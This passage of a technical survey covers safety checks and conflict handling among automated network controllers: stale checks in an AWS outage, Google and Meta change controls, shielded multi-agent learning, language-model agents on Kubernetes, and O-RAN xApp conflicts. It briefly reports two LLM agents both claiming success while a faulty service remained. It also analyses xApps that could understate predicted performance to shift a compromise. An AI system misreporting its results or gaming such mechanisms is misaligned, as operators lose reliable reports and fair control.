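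On 19 October, one of the programs was unusually slow. While it kept retrying, another applied a much newer plan everywhere. The slow program then overwrote that plan with its old one at the main address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. The old plan had passed an age check, but the result was long out of date. The faster program's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, leaving DynamoDB's main address with no network addresses behind it. New connections failed for almost three hours, and problems in other services lasted into the next afternoon. The individual updates were protected against interfering with each other, but the age check was not part of that protection. Repeating the check as part of each update would probably have prevented the overwrite.

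Equipment can also fail between a check and the command's execution. Statesman therefore retests the target state in every round and suspends accepted changes that have become unsafe, though a failure between rounds can still cause harm. The order of execution also matters, as it did for Morsy and colleagues' grid plans. The network splits if the south link goes down before the north link is back up. The network-operations survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns of such unsafe intermediate states.

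### Google and Meta's central controls

*CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 58% of the outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018 came from management operations. Google's CAPA system can check many kinds of changes centrally without modelling each one in detail. Only its thin "regulation layer" can make management changes to the network. An application must first *drain* the equipment it wants to change, which means moving traffic away from it. The layer blocks the drain until the rest of the network has enough spare capacity, and refuses changes to equipment that has not been drained. If a change has an unexpected side effect, the equipment it affects is therefore less likely to be carrying traffic.

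The capacity check cannot detect errors in the change itself, so the same faulty change could pass in every data centre. CAPA therefore also limits how many zones can change at once. After Google introduced CAPA, its annual rate of incidents fell by more than 73%, and the total duration of incidents relative to the size of the network fell by 82% over five years. These are before-and-after comparisons, but Liu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to CAPA because it was Google's main investment in reliability.

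*Safe Change Management in Meta Data Centers* (Meta, 2024) describes a service that monitors the health of whole data centres, regions and smaller groups of equipment. If one becomes unhealthy, the service locks it and pauses the rollout there. This can catch combinations of changes that no model predicted, but only after they have started to cause harm. Meta also tests routing changes on an emulated network before accepting them. It started another programme because engineers were changing the network in various ways, some without sufficient protection. Complete mediation is evidently hard to achieve even for a company that controls its own network.

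### One shield for all agents or several

Learned controllers that act in the same space have the same problem. Two robots may collide if they both move into the same empty cell. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues to several agents in two ways.

A *centralised shield* checks the combined move of all the robots. If that move is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one, changing as few robots' moves as possible. The computation needed to build the shield grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has five possible moves, two robots have 25 combinations, four have 625 and ten have almost 10 million. The possible positions multiply as well. On the four test maps, the researchers could not compute a centralised shield for more than two robots.

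*Factored shields* divide the map into blocks, each with its own shield. A robot can cross a border only if one shield allows it to leave and the other allows it to enter. Otherwise, it stays where it is. Each shield has to account for this possibility, so it cannot let another robot into a robot's cell until that robot has left.

Neither method allowed a collision. With factored shields, the robots needed between 0.3 and 2.1 more steps on average than with a centralised one, partly because of delays at the borders. On one map, their average reward fell from 74 to 38, while on the other three it was nearly the same or slightly lower. In two navigation tasks with four agents, factored shields prevented all collisions during training. Unshielded agents had 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other over 20,000 episodes, although they earned more reward in the second task.

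The robots' shield can be split because a collision involves only nearby robots. In the two-link example, separate shields for the north and south links cannot determine whether a command is safe unless they share information or follow an agreement made in advance. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses such agreements in a method called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. The north link's shield could let its link go down if it assumes that the south link's shield always keeps the south link up. The south link could then never be switched off to save energy, even when the north link was working.

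Statesman also splits its checking, with one checker per data centre and another for the border routers and the links between data centres. This is safe as long as changes in one group don't affect the rules checked in another.

### Language-model agents on a shared system

Language-model agents make stale checks more likely because they may spend minutes reasoning between reading the state and issuing a command. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, ran two agents at once on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The first agent had to find and repair services running a faulty software version. The second had to create a test copy of one of those services for an upcoming release. After the first agent had listed the services to repair, but just before it made the repair, the second agent copied the faulty version. Both agents reported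 success, but the faulty copy was not on the list and remained in the cluster, ready to receive live traffic. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided the error.

The standard database remedies worked poorly in ten tests where agents competed for the same resources. With locks, the agents often blocked each other and finished only 4% faster than running one at a time. When agents had to start again after each conflict, they were 7% slower than running one at a time and used 83% more tokens, the units of text that providers usually charge for. Without any coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded.

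CoAgent lets the agents continue, notifies them of changes that might affect their work, and has them repair only the affected steps. It was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time, and its success rate was within 5% of that baseline. Its guarantee depends on the language model correctly judging whether a change matters, and a low-cost model got this wrong in 5% of trials. CoAgent also carries out commands immediately and reverses any found to be in the wrong order. With the two links, the network would be split until the reversal, so CoAgent does not replace checking safety limits in advance.

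*Mnemosyne* (2026) is closer to Statesman. The language model only proposes changes. Conventional software checks them against fixed rules and the current state, and records accepted changes in a log before they take effect. An agent can therefore spend a long time preparing a proposal without blocking others, although the proposal may be out of date when the agent submits it.

Rejecting one of several conflicting proposals is more reliable than asking a language model to merge them. In an experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), software that compared versions caught all 45 conflicts between text changes, and every retry succeeded. When GPT-4o mini merged the same changes twice with identical instructions, the two results differed substantially in two thirds of cases.

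In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), an agent without information about the current configuration invented details in response to every request. When it had a plain-language description of the relevant configuration and a syntax check, 77% of its configurations were correct, compared with 46% when it had the raw configuration instead.

*Aether* (2026) gives agents a shared digital twin of the network, where they choose and run tests for the intended change. This can save time, but an agent that overlooks a side effect may also leave out the test that would reveal it. Statesman avoids this by checking the same rules after every proposal.

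Meta has also developed Confucius, a system of several language-model agents for managing its network, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs*. It represents each workflow as a graph of dependent steps, which helps the agents plan. There is little public evidence on how well such agents avoid conflicts with existing settings. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) introduces a benchmark to fill this gap. According to the paper, earlier tests of network agents contain few settings from other services, so an agent has few opportunities to cause such conflicts.

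## Detecting conflicts between control applications in a mobile network

Statesman can test two proposals together because its rules concern links and capacity, and a graph of the network includes both. In a mobile network, the effect of a command also depends on radio signals, traffic and where people are, and nobody has a complete record of which settings affect which results. This makes conflicts between applications hard to detect.

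A mobile network consists of base stations, each covering one or more areas called *cells*. Operators used to buy a base station and its control software from a single supplier, which resolved conflicts in its own way. *Open RAN* (open radio access network) divides the base station into parts with standard interfaces, so that operators can combine products from several suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry association, publishes the specifications. Control applications called *xApps* run on a shared controller, the *near-real-time RIC*, in control loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. One xApp may manage *handovers*, which move a phone's connection from one cell to another. Others may reduce transmit power to save energy, balance the load between cells, or divide a cell's capacity into *slices* for different groups of users.

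*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) estimates that a modern base station has more than 2,000 adjustable parameters per cell. It also estimates that 20 xApps, each adjusting five shared parameters, create about 10,000 possible collisions per control interval.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Each xApp sets certain parameters and is responsible for certain *performance measures*, such as throughput or the share of calls that drop. The operator sets targets for the important ones. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, summarise a technical report in which the O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict:

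- **Direct:** two xApps set the same parameter. For example, a slice manager and a load balancer may both change how many blocks of radio capacity a slice receives.
- **Indirect:** two xApps set different parameters that affect the same measure. For example, a load balancer changes the tilt of an antenna while a handover xApp changes the offset for comparing signal strengths. Both changes move the boundary at which phones switch cells, so both affect how well handovers work.
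- **Implicit:** two xApps each pursue their own goal but harm the network through a dependence that nobody has recorded. For example, an xApp that maximises service quality for one group of users may interfere with another that tries to keep handovers to a minimum.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, attribute the antenna example to the Alliance. They consider the Alliance's definitions incomplete and criticise two earlier studies for labelling indirect conflicts as implicit. Under their definition, an implicit conflict becomes indirect once someone records the missing link. Sharma and colleagues instead call a conflict implicit if one parameter changes another, as when a cell's bandwidth determines how many capacity blocks there are to share out. Engineers know that dependence well, so it need not be implicit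 under Wadud and colleagues' definition. Counts of "implicit" conflicts in different papers may therefore refer to different things.

Applications on different controllers can also conflict. *COMIX* (2025) distinguishes conflicts between xApps on neighbouring controllers from *vertical* conflicts between an xApp and an *rApp*, a slower application at a higher level. A detector with records for only one controller would detect at most an unexplained drop in service from either kind.

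### Catching direct conflicts before release

Software can detect a direct conflict before the second command takes effect, because it only has to compare the two commands. The O-RAN Software Community (O-RAN SC), which develops open-source software for these networks, describes such a check in *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023).

Its *conflict manager* records which settings xApps have recently requested for each phone. Before sending a command, an xApp can send the manager a list of the parameters the command would change. The manager compares the list with its record and reports whether the command may cause a conflict. If so, the xApp should discard the command. The manager also updates its record when it receives a list, so if two xApps send conflicting lists at almost the same time, the second should receive a warning even if the first has not yet sent its command.

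An xApp can, however, send a command to the base station without querying the manager first, in which case the manager only receives a copy. An xApp can also ignore a warning. The design therefore lacks complete mediation, and the manager gives advice rather than validating commands. The advice is also easy to misread, because the reply's "isRequestConflicting" field is true when there is no conflict. A programmer who relied on the name would send conflicting commands and discard the others.

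The 2023 design covered phones and left cells, slices and indirect conflicts for later. The specifications are still developing. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026) includes a new version of the controller's architecture with enhanced guidance services.

The manager could catch every direct conflict before release, without predicting anything, if every command had to pass through it and it kept each setting on record for as long as the setting mattered. O-RAN SC's manager deletes its entries after an adjustable time. If that time were 10 seconds, one xApp could reverse another's command after 11 seconds without a warning.

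A direct conflict is not always harmful. The second command may be a sensible response to new traffic, so refusing it automatically could be a false block. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) point out in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* that the controller has to choose one value or a compromise before anything reaches the network. This choice is a separate problem from detection.

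### Tracing a missed target back to a command

Indirect and implicit conflicts do not show up in a comparison of two commands. Wadud and colleagues' 2024 method therefore waits until a performance measure misses its target and then looks for the cause:

1. A performance monitor reports the missed target and the time.
2. The detector looks up which parameters affect that measure, according to its tables.
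3. It searches a log for a parameter that changed at that time and finds the xApp that changed it.
4. If this xApp is itself responsible for the measure, the detector reports no conflict. If a different xApp is responsible and both control the parameter, the conflict is direct. If they do not share the parameter but the tables link it to the measure, the conflict is indirect. If there is no such link, the conflict is implicit.

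A made-up network with three xApps shows how this works.

| xApp | Parameters it sets | Measure it is responsible for | Parameters known to affect that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving | transmit power | power consumption | transmit power |
| Handover | transmit power, handover delay | dropped calls | transmit power, handover delay, antenna tilt |
| Load balancing | cell offset, antenna tilt | traffic load | cell offset, antenna tilt |

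Suppose too many calls drop just after the energy-saving xApp has lowered the transmit power. The handover xApp is responsible for limiting dropped calls and also sets transmit power, so the detector reports a direct conflict. If the load balancer had changed the antenna tilt instead, the conflict would be indirect, because the handover xApp does not control the tilt but the table lists tilt as affecting dropped calls.

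The third case follows an example in Wadud and colleagues' 2026 paper. The load balancer changes the cell offset to move phones from a crowded cell to a neighbouring one while the energy-saving xApp lowers the neighbour's transmit power. The phones get a weak signal there, many handovers fail, and the load misses its target. Nothing in the table links transmit power to traffic load, so nobody could have predicted this conflict from it. The detector finds the power change in the log and labels the conflict implicit because no other label fits. An engineer who confirms the link can add it to the table, and the detector will then classify the next such conflict as indirect.

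Labelling by elimination also produces false detections. If a football match had just ended near the crowded cell, the load might have risen regardless of the xApps. The detector would still identify the energy-saving xApp as the cause if it changed the power at that moment. The method can also miss real conflicts, because it looks for a change at exactly the time of the alarm. Wadud and colleagues (2026) note that a power adjustment may take seconds to cause handover failures.

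The rules in their 2026 paper avoid attributing conflicts to some unrelated changes, but they miss more conflicts. They label a conflict implicit only if the changed parameter belongs to no xApp. In the crowded-cell example, two xApps control transmit power, so the newer rules would report no conflict, although the paper uses much the same example to explain implicit conflicts. The rules can also misclassify an indirect conflict as direct. If two xApps are both responsible for throughput and one changes a parameter that only it controls, that xApp appears on both lists the rules compare, so they report a direct conflict.

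In a simulation with five xApps, the 2024 method took 0.4 to 0.5 milliseconds per conflict, and Wadud and colleagues report 100% accuracy. The detector's tables listed the same relationships between xApps, parameters and measures that the simulation used. The result therefore shows that the rules were programmed correctly, but not how they would perform with incomplete tables.

The controller could also use the tables to warn when an xApp is about to change a parameter that affects another xApp's measure. But such changes happen all the time in a working network, and most do no harm. To tell whether a change will make a measure miss its target, the controller would have to predict the change's effect, for instance with a digital twin.

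### Classifiers trained on simulated conflicts

Wadud and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that hand-written rules become impractical with hundreds of xApps, and propose machine-learned classifiers instead. Training these classifiers requires many labelled conflicts, which live networks rarely provide, so the researchers wrote GenC, a generator that assigns parameters and measures to between 5 and 50 simulated xApps. GenC changes the parameters at random for a million steps and calculates the effect on each measure with a bell-shaped curve. Each record is then labelled using the 2026 rules.

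The three classifiers tested were a *graph neural network*, which learns from the links between xApps, parameters and measures; a Bi-LSTM, which learns from sequences of events; and a second graph neural network, trained with additional artificial examples of the rare types of conflict.

The table gives the results for 20 xApps. *Macro-F1* is the average of the classifier's scores for each class, so rare conflict types count as much as the common "no conflict" class. Each score combines the share of the class's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its detections of that class that are correct.

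| Classifier | Accuracy, few conflicts | Macro-F1, few conflicts | Accuracy, many conflicts | Macro-F1, many conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 99.8% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 71.3% |
| Bi-LSTM | 99.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| Graph neural network with added examples | 100% | 100% | 99.97% | 99.8% |

Even in the setting with many conflicts, only 8 to 10% of records contained one. A program that always answered "no conflict" would be at least 90% accurate, so the plain graph neural network's 95.8% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Its macro-F1 of 71.3% shows that it often got the rare types of conflict wrong.

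The added examples solved that problem, but the classifier still only learned to reproduce the rules' labels. If the rules miss a conflict, it appears in the training data as "no conflict", and the classifier learns the same mistake. The data also contain none of the implicit conflicts that matter most to operators, in which two xApps' commands interact in an unrecorded way. This is because GenC produces its implicit conflicts by changing parameters that belong to no xApp.

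A second test simulated 13 cells and 117 phones in central Dublin for nine minutes, again using the rules to label the data. An energy-saving xApp and a handover xApp both set transmit power, so the only possible labels were "direct conflict" and "no conflict". The plain graph neural network was 99% accurate, and the other two classifiers made no mistakes. They took about 0.12 milliseconds per classification, compared with 0.41 for the rules.

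That difference hardly matters for a controller that has at least 10 milliseconds. With 20 xApps, rules require only about 100 operations per log entry. Wadud and colleagues use the total for a million entries, about 100 million operations, to argue that rules scale badly, but a running controller needs to check only new entries. Keeping the rules and tables up to date for hundreds of xApps may be a bigger problem than computing time.

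### Reconstructing missing links

Machine learning is more useful for finding links that are missing from the tables. *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2025) uses a graph neural network for this, arguing that earlier methods assumed all conflicts were known in advance. Almohammedi and colleagues describe a similar method that uses GraphSAGE, a widely used type of graph neural network.

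GraphSAGE represents each item in a graph, such as a parameter or a measure, as a list of numbers. It repeatedly updates each list using the lists of the item's neighbours, so that items with similar connections end up with similar lists. A program can then use the lists to estimate whether two items with no recorded link should have one. In the three-xApp example, it might suggest a link between transmit power and traffic load if the two behave like other pairs known to be linked. The detector could then treat the crowded-cell conflict as indirect before it occurred.

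A predicted link is a hypothesis, and a wrong link would lead to false detections. Sharma and colleagues also question how well the evidence for reconstruction applies to real networks, because the evaluation they discuss assumed that measures respond to parameters along a bell-shaped curve, as in GenC. Real relationships are often irregular and change with conditions.

GRAPHICA, another graph-based method that Almohammedi and colleagues describe, predicts all three types of conflict and identifies the xApp that caused each one, even when some types are very rare in the data. An operator who knows about a conflict but not its cause may restrict the wrong xApp.

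### Telling causes from coincidences

Energy-saving xApps tend to lower transmit power at night, when there is little traffic and few calls drop. In the records, lower power may therefore appear to prevent dropped calls. Suppose that half the records are from the day and half from the night, and that power was low in 90% of the night records and 10% of the day records.

| Records | Dropped calls at low power | Dropped calls at high power | Apparent effect of lowering power |
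|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 1.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 points |
| Day | 3.0% | 2.0% | +1.0 points |
| All | 1.2% | 1.85% | −0.65 points |

Lowering the power increases dropped calls both by day and by night, but it appears to reduce them in the combined records because most of the low-power records come from the night. The time of day is a *confounder*, meaning it influences both the parameter and the measure. *Causal inference* corrects for it by comparing records from the same time of day and then averaging the differences. This gives an *average treatment effect* of +0.75 points. The separate effects for night and day are *conditional* average treatment effects, and they show that lowering the power does twice as much harm by day.

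Sharma and colleagues apply this approach to xApp conflicts. They train a model to predict each performance measure from the parameters, then use SHAP, a method that calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. If two parameters from different xApps contribute strongly to the same measure, the xApps may conflict. The researchers then draw a graph of the presumed causes and estimate the size of each effect, correcting for confounders. An operator can use these estimates to decide how much conflict to tolerate.

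The estimates are only as accurate as the graph. SHAP shows which inputs the model relies on, but not whether they cause the result, and nobody can correct for a confounder that is missing from the data. The evaluation also simulated only one base station and one phone on a video call, with bandwidth, capacity blocks, transmit power and the number of antennas chosen at random. Choosing these values at random removes most confounding from the start, although bandwidth still limits the number of blocks. A single cell has no handovers and no neighbour to share its load with, so the simulation could not reproduce the crowded-cell conflict.

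Data from a live network would be harder to use because an xApp with fixed rules, like the conventional controller in Luo and colleagues' cooling plants, may never vary a parameter independently of traffic. The data would then contain no records of different settings under similar traffic.

### Profiling xApps before deployment

PACIFISTA looks for conflicts before an operator installs an xApp. According to Almohammedi and colleagues, it runs applications in a *sandbox*, an isolated test environment, and builds a statistical profile of each one. It detects direct conflicts and conflicts over performance measures, and measures their severity as a statistical distance. The operator can then block combinations whose distance exceeds a threshold.

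One common measure of the distance between two profiles is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If throughput is below 20 megabits per second in 10% of one profile's measurements and 60% of the other's, the gap is at least 0.5. This measure captures changes that may not show up in an average, such as a few users losing most of their throughput while others gain.

Profiling can find a harmful combination of xApps even if nobody knows what causes the harm. Wadud and colleagues cite sandbox results in which an energy-saving xApp and an xApp that maximises throughput, each harmless by itself, halved throughput once their decisions began to oscillate. But a sandbox reveals only conflicts that occur under the conditions tested. Sharma and colleagues add that PACIFISTA's profiles do not show how a parameter's effect on a measure changes with the state of the network. An xApp that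 keeps learning after installation may also stop matching its profile.

The method is too slow to use during operation. Wadud and colleagues note that even ten xApps require offline analysis. A blocked combination also stays blocked even when it would do no harm.

### Slicing against per-user scheduling on a testbed

Nearly all the detection results so far come from simulations, where researchers know every link because they programmed it. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on a real radio with one cell and five ordinary smartphones in three slices.

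One xApp divides the cell's capacity between the slices, starting with about a third each. If a slice uses less than half of its initial share, the xApp takes away a quarter of that initial share. If a slice uses its full share, the xApp adds five percentage points, provided there is enough spare capacity. A second xApp, with one instance per slice, guarantees 40% of the cell's capacity to a single phone in each slice. Each guarantee has to fit within the slice's share, and all the guarantees together have to fit within the cell's capacity.

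The detector compared the commands that the xApps had logged. It recorded the following events in a 17-minute run.

| Label | Condition | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | a phone's guarantee exceeds its slice's share | 147 |
| Indirect | all guarantees together exceed 100% of the cell | 49 |
| Implicit | a slice's share changes at least four times within a set period | 11 |

The direct and indirect conflicts were certain to occur because no slice could receive more than 39%, so a guarantee of 40% could not be met, and three such guarantees add up to 120%. The second xApp repeated its commands every 15 seconds, and the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds, so the counts mainly reflect these intervals. Each recorded round produced three direct events and one indirect event, giving totals of 147 and 49. The experiment shows that the detector recognises contradictory commands on real equipment,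 but not how often xApps in a commercial network would conflict.

The labels also differ from the Alliance's, because a "direct" conflict here involves two different parameters, a phone's guarantee and a slice's share. A validator could check both this condition and the limit on the total before release, since both are simple arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues left conflict resolution off so they could observe the events.

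The paper treats the 11 implicit events with caution because fluctuating traffic can make the slicing xApp change its decisions repeatedly without any influence from the other xApp. The experiment did not establish whether traffic or the other xApp caused the changes, so it provides no confirmed example of an implicit conflict.

The detector also compares commands without measuring their effects. Over about nine minutes, slices used more than their maximum share in 39% of cases because the base station treated the maximum as a weight rather than a strict limit. A guarantee that appears impossible from the commands might still be met. The base station also rejected 11 of the 207 commands for individual phones because the phones had reconnected under new identifiers, but the detector still counted those commands. Sinha and colleagues did not measure whether any of the conflicts reduced the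 phones' speed or delayed their data.

Earlier testbeds had covered only direct conflicts. According to Sinha and colleagues, Sultana and colleagues demonstrated detection with one phone in 2024 and with three phones and two slicing xApps in 2025. Real examples of the other types of conflict are scarce, Wadud and colleagues explain, because most xApps are not open source, provoking a particular conflict takes carefully timed changes, and operators cannot risk causing failures in a live network.

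### Missed targets and threats to safety

Most of the conflicts in these studies threaten quality of service rather than safety. The Dublin simulation measured energy efficiency, power consumption, throughput, and the rates of handovers, failed handovers and dropped calls. Lower throughput makes downloads slower, and two xApps that undo each other's power settings waste electricity. An operator can reasonably let such a conflict happen, detect it afterwards and adjust the xApps.

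Dropped calls and lost coverage are more serious, because they can interrupt an emergency call or disconnect a vehicle or machine that depends on the network. The targets in these methods come from service agreements and may not reflect such dangers. Under a target of at most 1% dropped calls, for instance, a dropped emergency call counts the same as any other. An average for the whole cell can also stay within its target while a few streets have no signal. Even with a suitable target, a detector that responds only after calls fail is too late to help those callers.

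For these cases, an operator can set limits that hold whichever xApps are in conflict, such as a minimum transmit power for the only cell covering an area, or a minimum share of capacity for emergency services. A validator can check both limits as action constraints before it releases a command, and can refuse a dangerous command even if nobody has recorded the dependence behind it. Almohammedi and colleagues describe Safety Copilot, a system that intercepts commands AI applications issue through the near-real-time controller and checks them against predefined safety constraints before they take effect.

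## Resolving conflicts between control applications in a mobile network

After detecting a direct conflict, the controller has to choose one value for the disputed parameter. Suppose a coverage xApp has set a cell's transmit power to 40 dBm (10 watts), and an energy-saving xApp then requests 6 dBm (4 milliwatts).

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024) simulated this conflict in *QACM* and noted that an operator could avoid it by buying a single xApp that does both jobs, but this could restore the dependence on one supplier that Open RAN is meant to end. The xApps could also share data and learn to cooperate, but only if their vendors designed them to do so and agreed to share the data. Most resolution methods therefore leave the xApps unchanged and act on their commands.

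### Fixed priority

The simplest method ranks the xApps and blocks the lower-ranked one whenever two commands conflict. If coverage ranks higher, the power stays at 40 dBm. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) describes a framework that sends every xApp command through a component that can pass, change or block it. This provides the complete mediation that O-RAN SC's advisory manager lacks.

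Fixed priority needs no predictions, and Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested it on real radio equipment in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*. Their laboratory network had one cell, three phones and two slices. One xApp gave the first slice more capacity if that slice had more phones, while a second xApp always divided the capacity equally. With one phone in each slice, their formulas gave the same split. When a third phone joined the first slice, the first xApp set that slice's share to 58% and the second set it to 50%, and each repeated its command every 10 seconds.

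Without conflict resolution, the phones' speeds fluctuated, in one case by a factor of more than two. When the controller always rejected the second xApp's conflicting commands, the average standard deviation of the speeds fell from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. The average speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, but it varied so much between the 20 runs that the difference may be due to chance. Always rejecting the first xApp's conflicting commands would presumably have steadied the network just as well, so the test does not show that ranking the first xApp higher was right.

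A fixed ranking also does not adapt to circumstances. If coverage always takes priority, the power stays high at night even when a much lower setting would serve the few remaining phones. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) calls this approach simplistic. According to Almohammedi and colleagues, the paper proposes a trained scheduler that decides which xApps should be active under current conditions.

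### Locking a parameter for a time

A lock keeps the first command in force for a set period. Adamczyk and Kliks record each xApp's estimate of how long its command will apply, and compare new commands with those still in force. A controller could use the same record to refuse any conflicting command until the earlier one expires.

The outcome then depends on which xApp acts first. If the energy-saving xApp locks the power at 6 dBm for a minute, the coverage xApp cannot raise it in that time, even if calls are dropping. A high-priority lock that overrides an ordinary one, as in Microsoft's data-centre networks, would solve this problem but again require a ranking.

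Locking the transmit power still lets applications change the antenna tilt, although both affect coverage. Adamczyk and Kliks group parameters that influence the same part of the network. Locking a whole group would prevent these indirect conflicts, but it would also block more commands that are harmless.

### Calculating a compromise

Both methods described so far choose one of the two requests. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2023), in *Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN*, instead look for a value that suits both xApps reasonably well. The controller requests each xApp's range of acceptable values and its predicted performance at various settings. It converts the predictions to scores on a common scale and chooses the setting that gives the highest product of the scores, which game theory calls the *Nash social welfare function*. If the scale starts at zero, a zero score for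 either xApp makes the product zero, which discourages settings that leave one xApp with nothing.

If the operator considers one xApp more important, the controller maximises a weighted sum instead. The paper calls this a modified Eisenberg-Galle solution.

Neither objective considers whether the resulting performance is good enough. *QoS-aware conflict mitigation* (QACM) therefore adds a target for each xApp. For two xApps and a parameter value p, the three objectives are

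```
Nash:          maximise  u1(p) · u2(p)
Weighted sum:  maximise  w1 · u1(p) + w2 · u2(p)
QACM:          minimise  1000 · (w1 · d1 + w2 · d2) − (s1 + s2)²
```

Here u is an xApp's score, w is its weight, and d is the amount by which it misses its target. The indicator s is 1 if the xApp meets its target and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1.

In the following made-up example, the energy-saving xApp requests 10 dBm and needs a score of at least 6. The coverage xApp requests 40 dBm and needs at least 7. The weighted sum gives coverage a weight of 0.8, while QACM uses equal weights.

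| Power (dBm) | Energy score | Coverage score | Nash product | Weighted sum | QACM cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 2,999 |
| 20 | 9 | 5 | 45 | 5.8 | 999 |
| 30 | 6 | 7 | 42 | 6.8 | −4 |
| 40 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 7.4 | 2,499 |

If the energy-saving xApp acts first, a lock keeps the power at 10 dBm. The Nash product selects 20 dBm, and both the weighted sum and a fixed priority for coverage select 40 dBm. QACM selects 30 dBm, the only one of these settings that meets both targets.

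In the simulation by Wadud and colleagues, ten phones moved between two base stations. With equal weights, the Nash product selected 6 dBm and QACM selected 15 dBm. With a weight of 0.9 for coverage, the weighted sum selected 40 dBm and QACM selected 16 dBm. QACM narrowly missed one target in each case. At 15 dBm, energy consumption was at its limit, but throughput was 3% below its target. At 16 dBm, throughput met its target, but energy consumption was 5% over its limit.

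The comparison may also disadvantage the Nash method. The QACM paper rescales each measure to an average of zero, which makes some scores negative. As printed, its Nash formula multiplies these scores, so two very poor results can give a high positive product. The earlier paper avoided this by using a scale from 0 to 10. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because the QACM paper reports consumption under the Nash solution as 142% below its limit, which is impossible because consumption cannot be negative.

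### Compromises that satisfy neither application

QACM can choose a setting that misses both targets even when another setting would meet one. If each target in the table were one point higher, at 7 for energy and 8 for coverage, the settings of 10, 20 and 40 dBm would each satisfy one xApp, while 30 dBm would satisfy neither. QACM would still select 30 dBm, because missing both targets by one point carries a penalty of 1,000, compared with 1,499 for the next-best setting, 20 dBm.

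QACM does not guarantee that as many xApps as possible meet their targets, although Wadud and colleagues describe it as maximising that number. With a factor of 1,000, even small shortfalls usually outweigh the number of xApps that meet their targets. An operator might well prefer two small shortfalls to one large one.

The search range creates a similar problem because the controller searches from the lowest value that any xApp accepts to the highest, including any gap between their ranges. If the energy-saving xApp accepts 6 to 20 dBm and the coverage xApp accepts 25 to 40 dBm, the controller can choose 22 dBm, which neither accepts. An operator who cannot allow this needs a separate limit that applies to every compromise.

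### Gaining from false reports

An xApp can gain under these methods by understating its performance at settings it does not favour. In the original example, suppose the coverage xApp needs a score of only 5. Both 20 and 30 dBm then meet both targets, and QACM chooses 20 dBm because its search keeps the first of two equally good settings. If the coverage xApp reports a score of 4 at that setting instead of 5, QACM moves to 30 dBm, where the xApp's true score is 7. The same false report would also change the choice under the Nash product, because it lowers the product at 20 dBm from 45 to 36 and makes 30 dBm the best setting.

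This can happen unintentionally, because a prediction model that predicts worse results at low power than would occur has the same effect. But vendors also have a motive to do it deliberately, because operators will judge an energy-saving xApp by the energy it saves and a coverage xApp by its coverage.

The design offers some protection because the operator sets the weights and targets, so an xApp cannot claim a higher target. Wadud and colleagues also suggest that a separate xApp could make the performance predictions, which would prevent biased reports if that xApp came from an independent source. The controller could also compare each prediction with the measured result and give less weight to xApps that are often wrong in their own favour. Neither paper tests what happens when xApps misreport.

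### Checking whether the digital twin can be trusted

The controller can use a digital twin of the network instead of relying on the xApps' predictions. COMIX tries the conflicting commands on a twin and applies the one with the best predicted result. Almohammedi and colleagues point out that this method fails when the twin no longer matches the network, and propose a controller that monitors the twin's errors.

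In their example, the energy-saving xApp requests 10 dBm and the coverage xApp 46. The controller considers 21 evenly spaced settings from one to the other, and the twin predicts the *utility* of each:

utility = total throughput − w · transmit power in watts

The operator chooses w, the value of saving energy. After applying a setting, the controller compares the predicted utility with the measured one and updates a running average of the error:

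new average = 0.7 · old average + 0.3 · latest error

While the average stays below 1, the controller follows the twin. Otherwise, it returns to the setting with the highest utility it has measured so far. If a previously exact twin suddenly has a constant error of 3, the controller switches after two steps, and if the error is 1.2, it switches after six.

Almohammedi and colleagues simulated seven cells with 42 phones. To make the twin inaccurate, they set the neighbouring cells' transmit power in it up to 10 dB above the true value. *Regret* measures how far a method's utility falls short of the best possible, as a fraction of the difference in utility between the best and worst settings. The table averages over 20 random arrangements of phones, seven values of w and six levels of twin error. Its last column gives the share of two fixed targets, one for throughput and one for transmit power,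 that each method met.

| Method | Regret | Targets met |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with error check | 0.017 | 74% |
| Always the energy-saving request | 0.046 | 100% |
| QACM-style | 0.046 | 100% |
| Always the midpoint | 0.053 | 50% |
| Twin without error check (COMIX-style) | 0.159 | 72% |
| Always the coverage request | 0.665 | 50% |

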